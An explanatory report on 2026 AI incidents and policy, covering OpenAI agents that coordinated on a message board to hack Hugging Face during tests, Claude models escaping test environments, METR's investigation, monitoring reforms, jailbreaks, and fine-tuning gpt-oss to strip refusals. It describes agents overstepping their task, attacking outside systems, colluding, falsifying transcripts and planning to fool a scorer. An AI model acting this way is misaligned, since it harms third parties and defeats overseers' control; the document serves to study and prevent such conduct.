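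By July 4 the agents were using the internal service so heavily that it crashed. The next day security staff found that agents had gained administrator control over it. The staff took the service offline, blocked the routes they knew about and rebuilt it. Hacking tests resumed on July 7. Those leading the response did not know how significant the message board was, although another team had seen it in use six weeks earlier.

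The rebuilt service came online early on July 6. Agents were back on the internet just after midnight on July 8, less than 47 hours later.

The repair closed particular holes but did not change the model. The agents had trained during the weeks when the message board and internet access were available, and OpenAI later found that training had sometimes rewarded cheating and tampering with systems outside the task. After the repair, the agents looked for new holes. Waymo's first school bus fix also fell short, but its cars were not looking for another way past the buses.

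Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI accepts that it should have responded to some of them earlier.

### The attack

On July 10 an agent found working Hugging Face login credentials that users had accidentally exposed online, and shared them with other agents. Between July 11 and 13, agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, downloaded four private code repositories and took credentials for other internal systems. They also copied a limited amount of private data, some of it to publicly accessible places. On the way they had broken into an application belonging to a customer of the cloud computing company Modal, and used someone's account at another service. The attack did not affect OpenAI's customer data.

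Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16 without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, as a customer, to ask whether its data was safe. OpenAI found evidence of its agents' involvement only on July 20, after a separate alert about its own network, and told the public on July 21. Forlini (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI went about a week without knowing what its agents had done.

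The best figures for the scale come from an outside investigation by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, working with Redwood Research, an AI safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so only a small minority joined in. But of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 percent soon took part. Tests of one agent at a time would have given little warning of this, much as the trial of Critch and Russell's fictional advice bot did not show what happened when whole groups of friends used it.

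Within hours of making contact, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task, so they did not need the answers to the test. Their written reasoning shows that they expected the scoring program to check how they had obtained each flag, and METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how to fool that program. OpenAI's version of the scoring program made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

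OpenAI's technical report emphasizes agents looking for solutions online more. The difference matters for the remedy, because hiding the answers would do little about agents that already had them. Giving agents an acceptable way to stop would probably help more. OpenAI now says it is expanding training that rewards models for recognizing a broken task and asking for clarification or stopping safely.

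Many agents also wrote that the attack was outside their task. One hesitated over running unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead when another agent posted "GO". A few refused to take part, and one of them called the hacking "clearly unethical". This behavior fits what Shah and colleagues call misalignment and supports their advice to treat such a system as an untrusted insider.

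### Whether the public safeguards would have worked

OpenAI says the safeguards in its public products would have detected the behavior. If so, tools designed mostly to stop malicious users could have reduced an unintended harm. The evidence is better for some safeguards than for others.

The classifiers would have flagged the agents' work, but because the test consisted of hacking, they would presumably also have flagged the agents that followed the rules. Leaving the classifiers on would have defeated the purpose of the test. METR agreed that the classifiers would probably have blocked many of the actions in the attack, though it was not asked to examine this.

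OpenAI also reran the test with the standing instructions and surrounding software that it uses in public products. In these preliminary experiments, the models' tendency to attack systems outside the task could fall more than a hundredfold. With a hundredfold reduction in July, about seven agents would have attacked instead of 700. They would have had far less help from each other, but a smaller attack might still have made progress, because individual agents made some of the key discoveries.

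Monitoring is the most promising of these safeguards because a monitor that reads an agent's reasoning and alerts staff doesn't limit what the agent can show in a test until somebody steps in. OpenAI already had such monitors on many of its training runs and most of its internal coding work, but not on these tests. OpenAI says that its monitoring system, as of late August, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. But it had already used the incident to improve that system, so the system should do well on this case.

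An alert is useful only if somebody acts on it, and in June nobody stopped the run. Under OpenAI's new rules, staff who receive one of the most severe alerts are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This is arguably more important than the better monitor, because staff are now expected to pause the activity when they are unsure.

On most of the five questions, the incident looks like an ordinary unintended harm. Signs of it appeared weeks in advance. OpenAI controlled every copy of the model mainly responsible, and by July 25 it had stopped all training and use of that model. It had good reason to act, and it later paused some of its training of new models at considerable cost. But the agents adapted, whereas the usual argument for iteration assumes that faults do not. The early July repair dealt with a route the agents had used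 but did not change the agents themselves. Keeping hacking-capable models from the public, as some companies did in 2026, would not have helped, since the main model was never going to be released.

### Anthropic's tests and its October report

On July 30 Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had also got into real systems during hacking tests. In a later assessment, the company described these cases as narrower than OpenAI's. It found that each involved a single copy of Claude, which never tried to hide what it had done and sometimes tried to stop the task.

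The model may have attacked because it thought it was in a simulation. Fortune (2026) reported Anthropic's finding that a model called Claude Mythos 5 continued to believe this even after seeing evidence that it was on the live internet. But when Anthropic edited a transcript to make it clearer that the setting was real, the model still took offensive actions, so better labels on tests would not be enough. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* described a new classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment, blocks them, ends the task and alerts a person.

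Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on October 9, describes more cases, in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions on data and used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local government agencies in the United States. Anthropic notified the agencies and briefed the White House. It judged the effects minimal and the behavior much less serious than in the earlier incidents. Moon's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* (2026) describes the behavior more bluntly. Anthropic did not name the organizations, so outsiders cannot easily check which description is more accurate.

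*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reported that Anthropic also suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations. This is a blunter remedy than OpenAI's early July repair and probably a more reliable one, since nobody has to predict which route a model will try next. However, tests without live internet access are less informative about how a model will behave when it has that access. The suspension also does not cover Anthropic's everyday internal use of Claude, where some of the unintended actions took place.

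### What METR could examine in six days

OpenAI and Anthropic both asked METR to investigate. For the OpenAI case, two METR employees and one from Redwood Research spent six days on OpenAI's premises. They had planned on two, but went back twice for more data. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts that it had selected. After they noted that the data was incomplete, OpenAI gave them a much fuller set, bringing the total to about 1,300, and METR substantially revised its findings.

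METR accepted free computing credits but no payment. Its agreement with OpenAI limited the work to seven questions and to events between June 26 and July 13. These limits excluded how training had produced the behavior, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked and whether its planned fixes were adequate. They also excluded the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems, which continued until July 19. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, although METR says that, except where noted, nothing important to its conclusions was lost.

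The investigators could not run experiments on the main model because OpenAI had cut off access to it as a precaution after the incident, so they could study only what it had already done. They also had too much text to read themselves, so they gave much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. METR found that Sol made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing, and could not rule out that Sol had been deceptive. The agents had also falsified entries in about 7 percent of the transcripts, apparently as small experiments.

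Despite these problems, the figures of 1,200 and 700 are probably about right. The investigators traced a random sample of messages back to the agents that wrote them, and concluded that the agents in their data accounted for well over 95 percent of the relevant activity on the message board. Many of the transcripts had small gaps, so they recorded only a little over 90 percent of that activity. METR's account of why the agents acted as they did is less certain, because it depends more on summaries that nobody could fully check.

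METR also discloses that it wants companies to keep inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of its judgment calls about drafting and redactions. It stands by its conclusions.

Even so, preparing for an outside review can uncover problems. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. While collecting material for METR in August, it found a batch of transcripts that the search had missed, which included a fourth incident, from January, according to SecurityWeek.

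### Evaluators inside the laboratories

In an essay on September 12, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a more permanent arrangement called embedded evaluators. These are outside experts who work inside an AI company with roughly the access of an employee and judge whether its safety measures are adequate and work as described. Anthropic committed to accepting them.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, reported that embedded evaluators had since started work at Anthropic and that a voluntary White House accord had encouraged similar steps across the industry. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that the largest laboratories had already endorsed a slower pace of development within hours of the September essay. That endorsement alone does not place outside evaluators inside the laboratories.

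An embedded evaluator might have helped OpenAI in June. The company already had much of the information it needed, but one team had seen the message board in May, and other people handled the June alert and the July crash. An evaluator whose job was to look across teams would have had a better chance of connecting these events, but would still have needed the power to stop the test, or at least direct access to someone who had it.

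### Amodei's proposed rules

Amodei had argued in June, before the Hugging Face attack, that governments should regulate the most capable AI models somewhat as they regulate aircraft, with compulsory testing and the power to block or reverse a release. Anthropic's framework from that month would also require each developer to hire an independent evaluator with no financial ties to it. The Decoder reported that the framework included a system for rating and assigning evaluators, so that companies could not choose the most lenient one. Dean Ball's proposal would let developers choose their own evaluators.

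Amodei's November essay goes further and outlines a law for companies that develop the most capable ("frontier") models. The table applies the essay's main proposals to what happened at OpenAI.

| Proposal | Likely effect on an incident like the one in July |
|---|---|
| Risk assessments whenever a company starts training a new frontier model or using it internally, and public disclosure of serious incidents | Could help, because it covers models that the company never releases |
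| Compulsory testing by government agencies or organizations they license | Uncertain, because hacking tests carry the same danger |
| Embedded evaluators | Could help, if they can get a test stopped |
| A wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to develop the next one | Probably none, because the agents were taking a test |
| Government power to block releases, training or internal use | Would help only if officials knew of the danger in time |

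Compulsory testing would probably lead more organizations to run dangerous tests, some on less secure computers than OpenAI's. Government testers face risks too, since Britain's AI Security Institute has reported unsanctioned behavior by agents during hacking tests. A law that requires such tests should therefore also set standards for containing them.

### Whether the rules are too burdensome or too weak

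David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes his argument that big laboratories can absorb the fixed costs, especially if they sell a single family of models, but that these costs are too high for the many small custom models that businesses use.

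The point about fixed costs is sound. METR used about $400,000 worth of computing in its six days at OpenAI, not counting salaries. A yearly review at that price would take 8 percent of the revenue of a startup that earns $5 million, but only 0.004 percent for a company that earns $10 billion. But Amodei's requirements apply only to frontier companies, which presumably excludes a business that adapts a small model for its own use. Sacks's objection would be much stronger if Congress set the threshold too low.

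VandeHei and Allen reply that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models too, particularly those that people can download and alter. That is a reason to cover more developers, which would make the cost problem worse. Leaders at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft also called for limits or regulation at about the same time, but this adds little support, because large companies might do so out of real concern or because the rules would suit them. They were also not necessarily endorsing Amodei's plan. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, described the plan's reception outside Anthropic as chilly.

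Other critics think the plan is too weak. Lifland (2026) responded for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. Lifland supports the risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and thinks governments should be able to block dangerous models even though the decisions will be contentious. Lifland disagrees mainly about speed. The group's model predicts that a waiting period of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by only about two months. Anthropic's decision to put off training its next model by six weeks would delay dangerous capabilities by two or three days, because its other research continues.

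Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, which would require a deal with China. He wants AI research to pause as soon as possible while governments negotiate one. In his essay, Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" because he argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that companies can build it safely.

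The group's estimates are very uncertain, as Lifland acknowledges, and they measure only delay. A company could do a lot to secure a test environment in six weeks, regardless of how much that time delays some future capability. OpenAI let its hacking tests resume two days after it discovered that agents had taken over an internal service, and a few weeks of checking might have prevented the attack. But better test security would not resolve Lifland's larger worry that nobody yet knows how to make far more capable systems safe.

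By early December, eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, Congress had passed no new law on the subject. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reported that this could change when Democrats take control of both houses in January, though President Trump, who has dismissed calls for regulation, might oppose a bill.

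## GPT-2 and gpt-oss, two releases that could not be recalled

OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages in 2019 because it feared misuse, although writers on AI governance now usually recommend staged release as a remedy for unintended harm. OpenAI worried that people would use the model to write fake news, impersonate others in email or fill social media with abuse. In August 2025 it published another model, gpt-oss, without such stages, but only after its staff had trained a copy to be as dangerous as they could make it.

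OpenAI could shut down the main model behind the Hugging Face attack because it held every copy. GPT-2 and gpt-oss are open-weight models, so OpenAI had to take its precautions before releasing them.

### GPT-2 in four sizes

GPT-2 could write several coherent paragraphs from a short prompt. OpenAI trained four versions with different numbers of parameters, and the larger ones generally wrote better. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains that OpenAI released them one at a time so that its findings about the smaller models could guide its decisions about the larger ones.

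| Released in 2019 | Parameters | How often readers found selected fake news credible | Accuracy of a simple detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Not reported | 88% |
| May | 355 million | About 66% | Not reported |
| August | 774 million | About 75% | Not reported |
| November | 1.5 billion | About 75% | 74% |

The credibility figures come from Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain, who worked with OpenAI on the study. They gave GPT-2 the opening of a real New York Times article, had each version write 20 continuations and picked the three or four most readable. Readers believed the best samples from the two largest versions about as often as they believed real Times articles. In a follow-up study, Kreps and McCain automated the selection, which is closer to how a spammer would work. Many readers noticed mistakes but explained them away because the story sounded plausible.

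The simple detector had to tell GPT-2's text from human writing, and guessing would be right half the time. OpenAI later built a better detector that was about 95 percent accurate on the largest model's text, which is still too inaccurate to rely on alone. If one article in 100 came from GPT-2 and the detector was right 95 percent of the time on both GPT-2 and human articles, people would have written about five in six of the articles it flagged. Detectors trained on text from the smaller models also did worse on text from the larger ones, so defenders could not fully prepare for a later stage of the release by studying an earlier one.

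OpenAI also used the time to look for bias, an unintended harm. GPT-2 tended to associate the word "criminal" with men and "God" with Christianity. The two largest versions did not differ to a statistically significant degree in gender, racial or religious bias. OpenAI released the model with these biases and described them in the documentation, leaving users to account for them.

OpenAI looked for misuse by monitoring public forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organizing hate movements. It found some people discussing misuse but very few explicit plans, and no sign that anyone was writing the necessary code. OpenAI thought press coverage of GPT-2 had prompted the discussion, which had declined by mid-May. Such monitoring misses people who keep quiet, and OpenAI acknowledged that governments and sophisticated criminals could be working on misuse unseen. Researchers at the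 Middlebury Institute, another partner, showed that GPT-2 could write consistent extremist text after some extra training, so the model could be misused even though OpenAI had not seen it happen.

### Students' copies and the value of waiting

Students at two universities built their own versions of GPT-2 before OpenAI released the largest one. Connor Leahy, at the Technical University of Munich, intended to publish a copy but decided against it after talking to other researchers. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, of Brown University, published a similar model in August, partly to show that it was feasible.

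A delay keeps a model from people only until somebody else publishes an equivalent. OpenAI held back its largest GPT-2 model for nine months, but the Brown model appeared after about six, so the last three months probably did little to keep such a model from anyone who wanted one. Before announcing GPT-2, OpenAI was unsure whether or how soon other laboratories would publish something similar, and it later had trouble finding out how far the copying had gone. It had also described its method and published a small version, which helped others build a large one.

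Waiting can still be worthwhile if defenders use the time. In May OpenAI published text samples from all four versions, so people building detectors could work with the largest model's writing six months before anyone could download the model. The delay may also have deterred people without the skill to reproduce GPT-2, and OpenAI expected its staged release to affect mostly less capable attackers. It is unclear how much the delay contributed to the low level of visible misuse, since GPT-2 may not have been good enough to be worth misusing.

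Each stage was also permanent. If OpenAI had discovered a serious problem in June 2019, it could have withheld the two remaining versions, but the two it had already published would have stayed in circulation. Waymo, by contrast, can take its cars out of a city if something goes wrong there.

A company can avoid this problem by first letting people use a model only on its own servers. Stability AI tried this in 2022 with its image generator, Stable Diffusion, and planned to publish the weights later. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) reports that the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release. It also says that serious research on a model's social effects takes at least weeks and sometimes years. A company that shares weights with selected people can't fully monitor whether those people pass them on. Staged release therefore depends on good security, even when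 the company plans to publish the weights eventually.

### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

OpenAI offered GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, only through its own service. By the time it released open weights again with gpt-oss, other companies had published many capable models, usually after measuring how often they refused dangerous requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) point out in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that this tests the model as released, whereas a determined attacker will change it first. They decided to make such changes themselves through fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model.

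OpenAI's researchers first rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusal rate close to zero without making it less capable. They then trained one copy on biology and web browsing, and another on 264 practice hacking problems. They wanted to simulate a skilled attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing but could not build a comparable model from scratch.

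They compared the results with those of o3, an OpenAI model available only through the company's service, and of open-weight models from three Chinese companies. OpenAI had rated o3 below the "High" level of its safety framework in both subjects. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

The altered biology model beat o3 on only one of OpenAI's own tests, by one point, and did worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. In tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, the altered model did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

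The hacking version hardly improved on the original gpt-oss. The original had never refused the hacking tests, so removing its refusals made no difference, and most of its failures came from general weaknesses such as giving up too soon. No model tested, including o3, could complete an attack on any of the simulated computer networks without hints.

OpenAI published gpt-oss partly because of these results. They are reassuring about the model's capabilities but less so about its safeguards. Most of the improvement in biology came from removing the refusals and adding the browser, so an attacker might get much of it for far less than a million dollars.

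### Marginal risk

The decision also relied on marginal risk, the harm that a release makes possible beyond what people could already do with existing technology. A new model adds little if people can already download one that answers the same questions equally well. On most of the biology tests, at least one other open-weight model already scored about as well as the unaltered gpt-oss.

The comparison with other open-weight models was cautious in one respect. Wallace and colleagues gave malicious training only to gpt-oss, so they probably overstated its lead.

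The comparison with o3 is more open to criticism, because OpenAI could monitor how people used o3 and close their accounts. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss in biology with a version of o3 that did not refuse requests, to represent what an attacker might get by tricking the public version. That attacker would still have had to avoid being noticed. An unmonitored copy of gpt-oss that knows about as much biology could therefore add more risk than the scores indicate.

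Wallace and colleagues themselves warn that many small increases in risk can add up to a large one. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at 60 points on some test, the best open-weight model scores 40, and every developer considers it acceptable to add three points. The seventh such release will score 61, although each developer can truthfully say that its own model made little difference. This is a structural risk in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's sense, since no single release explains the result. Wallace and colleagues therefore recommend considering the absolute level of risk as well as the increase from each release.

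Open-weight models have since become much better at hacking. The Decoder reported that by July 2026 government testers had found that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could autonomously attack small, weakly defended company networks when directed to and given initial access. These tests differed from OpenAI's, but the contrast with the models of a year earlier is large.

A test before release also can't anticipate better methods of attack. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was limited, that their tools were fairly simple, and that someone might get further by restoring the material OpenAI had filtered out. The "worst case" in their paper's title is the worst that OpenAI could produce in 2025, and anyone who kept a copy of gpt-oss can try later methods on it.

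### Why rollbacks and bans stop working

OpenAI could replace the flattering version of ChatGPT for everyone, but people who have downloaded an open-weight model can keep using it after the developer releases a new version. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes the first International AI Safety Report, which found "no way to implement a wholesale rollback of all existing copies".

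A developer cannot ban someone who runs its model on their own computer, because that person has no account to close and the developer sees none of their requests. The developer also cannot rely on the model to refuse. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the safeguards of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. It noted that users who host such a model themselves can get around its safeguards, even if those safeguards resist trick prompts well.

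The largest models are a partial exception because few people can run them. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so even at half a byte each, its weights take up 1.4 terabytes, far more than an ordinary computer can hold in memory. Most people have to use it through a hosting company, which can close accounts. But a customer can move to a less careful host, and a government or a rich criminal group can buy its own machines.

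Open-weight releases are poorly suited to iteration when judged by the five questions. Developers can measure a model's abilities before release, but they can't see what people do with it offline. They also can't withdraw the model, so even a developer with every reason to act can do little. Attackers adapt, and they can retrain the model itself. Any safeguard that survives in the weights affects everyone who downloads them, so a model that knows less about dangerous biology may also be less useful to a student or a vaccine researcher.

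### Removing dangerous material from the training data

If people can easily strip out a model's refusals, a developer might do better to keep the model from learning dangerous facts. OpenAI filtered hazardous material out of gpt-oss's training data and also cut several biology datasets by about half. Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss still did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not cut in this way, so gpt-oss evidently still had plenty to learn from.

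O'Brien and colleagues removed much more. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and tested them with multiple-choice questions about relatively harmless biology, as a stand-in for knowledge of biological weapons. Their strictest filter dropped every document that contained at least two terms from a blocklist, about 8 percent of the documents in the main stage of training. The filtered models did much worse than unfiltered ones on the biology questions but about as well on other subjects.

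O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing biology. Previous safeguards, which developers add after the main training, usually fail within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words). But the attack took only about 17 hours on two processors, which probably cost little more than $100 to rent. OpenAI had assumed an attacker with about ten thousand times as much to spend. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that longer training would be cheap, but they think good data on real weapons would be hard to get.

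O'Brien and colleagues also found that the filtered models could use a passage containing the answer when given one, much as an AI agent could use a page it found online. A different safeguard, which disrupts the model's processing of dangerous subjects, helped prevent this. But no combination of safeguards withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the passage.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, later tried a more precise filter. They removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, because a model can learn from small fragments of text, as GPT-2 did when it picked up some basic French from phrases scattered through English web pages. The researchers used medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject and trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. The largest filtered model predicted medical text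 only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power, compared with about one thirtieth for whole-document filtering. Both methods worked better as the models grew, which is encouraging because the models people worry about are much larger.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tested how much medical text an attacker would need to undo this kind of work. For a model with about a billion parameters, trained with document filtering alone, 100,000 tokens (about 15 research papers) were enough to bring its predictions of medical text up to the level of an unfiltered model. When they filtered the data and also, at intervals during training, pushed the model to get worse at predicting some of the removed documents, the attacker needed about 2.1 million tokens, or roughly 300 papers. That is a twentyfold improvement, but 300 papers would still not be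 much of an obstacle if they were easy to find.

O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models resisted 300 million tokens, and the apparent contradiction with this result probably has a lot to do with what each team measured. A model can get better at predicting medical text by learning the vocabulary and style of medical papers, and still know few of the facts that a multiple-choice test asks about. Neither result shows how well filtering would work for actual weapons knowledge in a much larger model such as Kimi K3, which has about 400 times as many parameters as the largest model in these three studies.

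Hacking is probably harder to filter out than biology, because it draws on the general programming skill that customers want. Before Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026, it removed cybersecurity material from the model's training data and practice tasks but kept general coding, according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026). *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, still found that the model did about as well on three new simulated networks as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, released in June.

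Nobody outside Moonshot can test the model it would otherwise have published, so its changes may still have had some effect. But they may have come too late. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the new model is built on the same base as Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its later training. If so, it may have kept what the base model had learned about hacking. The weights of Kimi K3 itself were already public.

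Moonshot also used a form of marginal-risk reasoning, saying it aimed not to publish weights that would extend the "absolute frontier of cyber capability". A model can meet that standard and still be the most capable hacking model that anyone can download, as long as a closed model is more capable.

### The case for open weights

Publishing weights lets outsiders look for unintended harms that the developer missed. Buolamwini and Gebru could study only the answers that the face recognition services returned, but a researcher with the weights can examine how a model produces its answers and repeat a test years later on the same version. OpenAI also can't cut off researchers' access to gpt-oss, whereas it did cut off access to the main model that METR was investigating.

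Solaiman also argues that closed development concentrates power in a few rich companies, and that a system is more likely to work badly for some groups when fewer perspectives go into building it. Openness makes independent audits easier but risks harder to control.

Some of this research doesn't require publishing the weights. While OpenAI withheld the larger versions of GPT-2, it arranged for four outside organizations to study misuse, detection and bias. But each agreement took a lot of negotiation, and OpenAI decided whom to work with. Open weights are better for researchers whom a company would rather avoid.

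Defenders also benefit from open weights. When Hugging Face investigated the attack by OpenAI's agents, it first tried commercial American models, but their safety restrictions stopped them from analyzing some of the malicious code. It used a Chinese open-weight model instead, Hall reports in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*. The restrictions hindered a victim trying to understand an attack, which is a clear example of the misuse-use tradeoff. Hanna Foerster, a computer scientist at Cambridge, told Hall that academics who study offensive hacking find it much harder than defensive researchers to get special access to closed models.

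Both sides also have commercial interests. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after it introduced Kimi K3 because it had run out of computing capacity. By publishing the weights, Moonshot could spread the model by letting other companies run it on their own computers. Dean Ball, who proposed the liability shield and now works for OpenAI, has said that a world dominated by open-weight models could lead to "full AI communism". OpenAI earns its money mostly from closed models, which Chinese companies are undercutting on price.

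### The gap in late 2026

The best open-weight models are now a few months behind the best closed models available to the public. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) took each open-weight model's score on a general index and looked up when a public closed model had first reached it. CAISI (2026) used its own tests to make a similar comparison for GLM-5.2. The table measures each gap from the weights' release date, or from the release month if the exact date is unavailable.

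| Open-weight model | Ability | Closed model that had reached the same level | Gap | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June) | General | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 (June) | Hacking | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 4 months | CAISI |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (November) | General | Claude Fable 5.1 | 64 days | Raschka |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (November) | Hacking | Claude Mythos 5 | About 5 months | AISI |
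| Amazon Ergo (December) | General | Claude Fable 5 | 175 days | Raschka |

The gap grows again between releases. By December 3, Kimi K3.1 Pro, still the leading open-weight model, was 93 days behind. These figures leave out unreleased models that companies use internally, so the gap to the true frontier is probably larger.

The leading American open-weight model, Ergo, was about three months behind the leading Chinese one. American rules on publishing weights would therefore not cover the most capable downloadable models, which people outside China also download. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Hall he doubted that restrictions on American developers would keep comparable models from malicious people elsewhere.

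China could restrict open-weight models itself. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, argues that the Chinese government wants both openness and control but has not decided how to balance them. In October it proposed export controls on some AI hacking tools, but Moonshot still published its model weights the following month.

A closed developer's restrictions therefore work for only a limited time. In July AISI estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking, down from six to ten months through most of 2025, and its December results suggest that the gap has changed little since. If a closed model is good at finding weaknesses in widely used software, the software's maintainers have about that long to fix them before anyone can download an equally good model.

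## Hacking-capable models held back from the public in 2026

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced a model that it considered too good at hacking to sell to the public. Over the next eight months, access control became the main remedy for misuse of the strongest AI models, either because a company chose it or because the US government insisted on it. The case for access control depends largely on how much software defenders can repair before open-weight models catch up.

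### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), its new model Claude Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious flaws that an attacker could exploit, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw went undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another went undetected for 16 years in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. The model also combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to turn an ordinary user's account into complete control of the machine. Developers had patched the OpenBSD, FFmpeg and Linux flaws by the time Anthropic described them.

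Anthropic gave the model to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. It offered them up to $100 million in free use of the model and donated $4 million to groups that support open-source software, which has public code that volunteers often maintain. Before any wider release, the company wanted safeguards against misuse that could detect and block the model's most dangerous output. It planned to refine them iteratively on a less capable public model first.

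On June 2 Anthropic added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the company chose them based on how much damage an attacker could do through their code. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also received access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

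### Fable 5 goes offline

Hours after that expansion, President Trump signed an executive order on AI security that CyberScoop described as "scaled-back". The order set up a framework for the government to examine the most advanced models for up to 30 days before public release. Participation was voluntary, and officials had not finished designing the process by late June, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026).

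Anthropic then tried a general release. On June 9 it announced Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards that block or limit its work in dangerous areas. On June 12 the government ordered Anthropic, under export control rules, to cut off access to Fable 5 and the new Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those who worked at Anthropic. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

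The letter did not explain the government's concern in detail. In *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it understood that officials had heard of a jailbreak, a method of getting around a model's safeguards. The technique had turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities, which Anthropic said other public models could find without a jailbreak. Government and private testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, one that would unlock a wide range of hacking.

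Anthropic had a strong incentive to play the problem down, but it had some outside support. Alex Stamos, a Stanford cybersecurity expert who had reviewed an analysis of the research behind the complaint, told reporters that almost nobody in the industry saw a factual basis for the order. Anthropic suspects that no developer can currently make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, and it argued that a government that recalls a model over one narrow jailbreak would therefore have to recall nearly all of them. That seems right, though it doesn't settle how serious a jailbreak must be to justify a recall. Anthropic also objected that the government had acted without a fair and transparent process set out in law.

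On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, while Fable 5 stayed offline. Fable 5 is the version with more safeguards, but hundreds of millions of people had access to it, and they are much harder to watch than a short list of known organizations.

The government lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had worked with government agencies and Amazon on a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time. According to ICTbusiness' *US Lifts Export Controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 AI Models*, Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier might also block innocent requests more often.

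### Sol, Argon and the November pause

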